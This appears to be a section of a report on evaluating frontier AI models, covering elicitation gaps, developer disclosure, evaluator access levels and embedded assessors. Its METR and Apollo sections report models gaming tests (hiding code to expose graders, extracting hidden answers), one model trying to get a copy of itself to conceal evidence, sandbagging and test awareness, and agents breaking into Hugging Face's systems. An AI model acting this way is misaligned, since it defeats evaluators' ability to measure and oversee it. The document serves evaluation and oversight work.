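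In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such gains. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers, and used that rating to predict benchmark scores. For January 2026, they predicted 54% on the SWE-bench Verified software tasks with a simple harness and 87% with the best public harnesses. On the Cybench hacking tasks, they predicted 55% and 66%.

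The 87% forecast was probably a little high. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an average of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 as of April 2026. The difference of about 6 points is smaller than the typical error of 9.5 points that Pimpale and colleagues found when they tested the method on past data. They had expected the method to forecast too low, because it ignores the growing use of computation at test time.

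Even an accurate forecast of this kind wouldn't give a margin that applies to every benchmark. The predicted gap between the two levels of elicitation was 33 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 on Cybench. A simple harness was predicted to reach 90% about 22 months after the best harnesses on SWE-bench Verified and 6 months after them on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap was smaller because people had put far less effort into elicitation there. A small gap in past data can therefore mean that elicitation has had little work, which is a reason for a larger margin.

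Percentage points also transfer badly between models. A gain of 29 points is impossible for a model that already scores 80%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The table applies each of four gaps described earlier, in log-odds, to a hypothetical new model that scores 20%.

| Past gap | Scores | Gain in log-odds | New model's score would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 on GAIA Level 2, worst and best harness | 76.4% to 82.2% | 0.4 | 26% |
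| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified | 33% to 62.2% | 1.2 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum reasoning | 62.7% to 98.6% | 3.7 | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on memory errors | 5% to 71% | 3.8 | 92% |

With a threshold of 50%, the new model would pass if the margin were based on either of the two smaller gaps and fail if it were based on either of the two larger ones. We can't tell from the new model which case it resembles. The GAIA experiment showed that the gap doesn't reliably shrink as models improve, so greater capability alone doesn't justify a smaller margin. The four cases also aren't a random sample, since people are more likely to publish a dramatic improvement than a failed attempt at one.

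AISI gives another measure, citing research that found elicitation gains comparable to those from 5 to 20 times as much training compute. This range is also wide, and converting it into a change in score requires knowing how the tested ability improves with compute, which outsiders seldom know for a closed model.

Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and could read 4,766 of them in full. The best model in the typical paper was 10.45 points behind the strongest available model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap is between different models, so it doesn't show how much better the tested model could have done in another configuration.

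The size of the gap is also uncertain. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date and score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result shows that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed dates.

The audit found that only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied to their model, such as reasoning mode, tools and harness. Of the papers that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the difference between two published scores came from elicitation, so the literature can't provide a reliable distribution of past elicitation gaps.

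Past gaps therefore justify a margin, and show that a few points may be far too little, but they don't determine its size for a new model. Evidence from the new model itself is better. METR suggests asking another team to try to improve substantially on the first team's score. If the second team gains more than the margin, the margin was too small. Finding no gain is weaker evidence that the margin was large enough, especially when both teams had the same access and used similar tools.

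## Developer disclosure and evaluator access

Two outside teams can miss the same ability because both lack information the developer has, such as which file-editing tool the model used in training. The developer can often remove this kind of uncertainty with one sentence or one changed setting. However, each disclosure helps with only some of the unknowns, and some disclosures are much easier to check than others.

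| Disclosure | Uncertainty it reduces | How an evaluator can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Chance variation on short answers, unannounced changes to the model | Ask the same question many times and compare the frequencies |
| Raw reasoning | Whether a failure was a refusal or deliberate, and whether a success was a cheat | Partly, by comparing the reasoning with what the model then did |
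| Fine-tuning | Whether a skill is hidden or missing | Train on a simple task and see whether the score changes |
| Version with reduced safeguards | How far refusals and filters lower the score | Count refusals, and compare its scores on harmless tasks with the product's |
| Harness guide | Failures caused by an unsuitable harness | Run the same tasks with and without the guide |
| Serving details | Precision, routing, fallbacks and hidden attempts | Mostly on trust, unless the provider offers hardware attestation |
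| Written answers about training | Whether training could have made the scores or the reasoning misleading | On trust, unless the evaluator sees internal records |

Token probabilities help most on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.9 on half of 200 questions and 0.5 on the other half. An evaluator who samples one answer per question will get a score of about 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. An evaluator who reads the probabilities directly removes the luck of the run and leaves only the luck of the question sample, which is

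$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{200}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 points. The benefit is much smaller when the model reasons before it answers, because the final probability then depends on the chain of thought it happened to write.

Briefly disclosing how a model is served can also prevent a bad test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model, and that a smaller version of each took over once a user reached a usage limit. A test of "GPT-5" through ChatGPT could therefore have mixed four models, while the API gave direct access to the reasoning model. The card also says that OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations with the "pro" setting, which used parallel computation, because it considered the ordinary reasoning model's results strong proxies. Disclosing this decision allowed outsiders to dispute it.

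### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union now formally expects developers to make some of these disclosures. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume that a developer who follows it complies with the EU's AI Act.

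According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its test-time compute, harness and tools. The standard resembles the quantity $C_a$ defined earlier, because the effort required of the evaluator depends on what the misuser could do.

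Appendix 3.5 of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires independent external evaluations. According to the Code's page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can claim an exemption only if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The Code asks developers to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before, and match them to three standards the Code uses to define "appropriate".

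| Level | Added access to the model | Added information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, earlier checkpoints, raw reasoning, a helpful-only version, classifiers switched off | System prompt, available tools, dual-use topics in the training data, details of safeguards | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, classifier responses | Sampling settings, tool configurations, internal evaluation methods | State of the art |
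| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of training data, design of the developer's harness, full internal evaluation reports | More innovative |

The match between levels and standards is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. They treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code but warn that following best practice, or even the state of the art, may not be enough to comply.

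AL1 seems too low to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning, one of the examples given for Appendix 3.2, is the most reliable way to tell a hidden skill from a missing one, but outside evaluators can do it only at AL2. If the developer's own staff do the fine-tuning instead, the outside evaluator has to take the most important part of the upper bound on trust.

The levels are also an imperfect guide to what an evaluator should request first. The design of the developer's harness appears only at AL3, after sampling settings at AL2, although sampling settings usually matter less and the choice of harness changed one model's ARC-AGI-3 score by 36 points. The order probably reflects the information's sensitivity as well as its usefulness. Charnock and colleagues let developers combine items from different levels, so an evaluator could ask for a harness guide without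 asking for the rest of AL3.

Time limits how much evaluators can do with the information and access they get. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five working days may not be enough to read detailed documentation, let alone build a new harness and rerun the failures. With longer access, however, the developer may change the model during the evaluation and release a different version from the one tested.

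### What METR could conclude about GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

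A chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging is reassuring only if training did not teach the model to leave such signs out. An evaluator can't tell this from the chain of thought alone, so the strength of this evidence depends on the developer's account of training.

METR continued to rely on such answers. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It also concluded that the model had no risk-critical changes in architecture or training incentives, which task scores could not have established. Many of METR's checks that it had not badly underestimated the model depended on specific assurances from OpenAI.

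In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with more help than most outside evaluators get. METR lists API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. It doesn't list fine-tuning or token probabilities, so its access to the model was close to the AL1 access level in Charnock and colleagues' paper.

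The time horizon was still extremely uncertain, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Invented numbers show why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed honestly, two fail honestly and four are cheats. Solving the time-horizon curve from earlier for $h$ gives

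$$h = t\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $P$ is the success rate at task length $t$. The table uses a shallow curve, with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | 7 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 4 of 6 | 64 hours | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
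| Count as success | 8 of 10 | 256 hours | Over 270 hours |

A real fit uses tasks of every length, but when a model solves nearly all the short ones, the result depends largely on the few long ones. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all of METR's data on several long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

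More access to the model, such as to its raw reasoning, could help METR recognise cheating, but it couldn't show whether the model would have solved the same task honestly. To find that out, METR would have to rerun the tasks after closing their loopholes or changing the instructions, since it believes prompt wording also affects how often models cheat. In a cyber evaluation, the cheating might itself be informative, because breaking into a test environment takes some of the skills an attacker needs.

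Although the independent measurement failed, METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had measured and shared.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's bad behaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says no traditional pre-release test can tell which, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

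### OpenAI's reporting recommendations

A month before the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI published its recommendations for outside evaluators, the playbook quoted in earlier sections. OpenAI asks evaluators to state in each report what claim the test supports, what the tasks contain, which system and safeguards they tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how they checked that the result is valid. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they should call it a lower bound.

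The recommended validity checks cover cheating, refusals, contaminated tasks, broken tasks and sandbagging. OpenAI illustrates cheating with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which the time horizon roughly halved, from about 13 hours to about 6, after human reviewers removed successes that came from cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures differed by a factor of more than 20, so reporting only one of them would have been far more misleading.

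Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. The model answered correctly even when it had a reason to underperform. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the control runs. Without access to the reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

OpenAI's recommended list of what to report about the tested system has two gaps that matter for outside estimates. It leaves out the inference engine, numerical precision and routing, and it makes the evaluator responsible for reporting, though evaluators often don't know these details. A matching list of what developers should tell evaluators would help more. It could start with whether the tested service was the one customers use.

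### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November.

At Anthropic, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third, which adds this employee-like access.

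OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, each with its own scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model.

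| Assessor | Subject | Main limits on access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto, and METR can publicly question redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Four months, with staff that OpenAI has approved for interviews | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
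| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with selected models and tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Some of the terms restrict the evidence evaluators can publish more than their conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

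Critics objected that the access fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, but it still goes well beyond what an API account provides.

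Developers may also give a small team more records than it can review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation in which three researchers, two of them from METR, had six days at OpenAI to study how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

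The arrangement at Anthropic is probably more useful for estimating capabilities than those at OpenAI, which mostly concern alignment and monitoring. The exclusion of model architecture is a limited handicap for METR, because knowing the parameter count does little to improve elicitation. Knowing how the model handles long contexts would matter more. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

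### The dispute over confidentiality

Developers give three main reasons for withholding details. Some information could help people misuse a model. An evaluator who tests the classifiers, for example, learns how to get past them. Other information, such as the amount of compute or the training methods, is commercially valuable, and evaluators who work with several companies could reveal it to a rival. Finally, every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In 2024, researchers extracted hidden widths from token probabilities, which shows that even limited access can reveal a trade secret.

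Evaluators acknowledge these risks, and METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can manage most of the risk with measures common in other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of what each evaluator opened, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them. Evaluators can also fine-tune a model or read its activations through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

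Control over publication is harder to settle. Reuters reported, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express), that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October 2026, after each had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings said the information companies most want to protect can be the information needed to judge a risk.

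METR lets developers share information confidentially and is open about the terms. It considers a developer's check of a report for trade secrets reasonable. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report, and METR says their review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

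Such a right weakens a favourable report even if the developer never uses it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator would detect this 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.2}{0.1\times 0.2+0.9}\approx 2.2\%.$$

Now suppose the developer would secretly remove half of all unfavourable conclusions. A dangerous model would then get a clean report 60% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of danger after such a report would be

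$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9}\approx 6.3\%.$$

Under the 4.8% cutoff from the earlier example, the first report would justify release and the second would not, even though the evaluator did the same work for both. If the evaluator can always announce that the developer removed a conclusion, a report without such a notice is as informative as in the first case. The right to disclose redactions may therefore matter more to readers than the redacted details.

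METR has used non-public information from developers in several reviews. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models and answered questions. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could reveal, and METR then wrote the public version. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for the redactions. In a 2025 review, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence.

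### Claims that outsiders still have to trust

Evaluators can check some developer claims more easily than others. They can test a harness guide in an afternoon, but they cannot learn which data a developer left out of training by querying the model. They can only partly check whether a version with reduced safeguards is otherwise the same as the product, because matching scores on harmless tasks make this more plausible but do not prove it.

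Evaluators can make some written answers easier to check by asking for specifics. If a developer reports an internal score of 64% on a specified set of 200 tasks, along with the harness and budget used, the evaluator can rerun the tasks and notice a discrepancy. A general answer such as "We tested the model thoroughly" is impossible to refute. Precise answers are also more embarrassing for the developer if a leak or a later investigation contradicts them.

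Embedded assessors can compare a developer's answers with training records and logs, but the public can't, so readers have to trust the assessor instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the assessor is independent, but the companies choose their assessors, and OpenAI approves the individual staff members Transluce sends. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies provide the access and tokens it needs.

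Developers can also refuse access altogether. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, a month before it gave METR employee-like access.

Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will also receive the complete findings, including results on internal-only models, and can compare them with what the public sees. The committee is independent of the company's management but is still part of OpenAI's structure, so Transluce will be the only outside party able to make that comparison.
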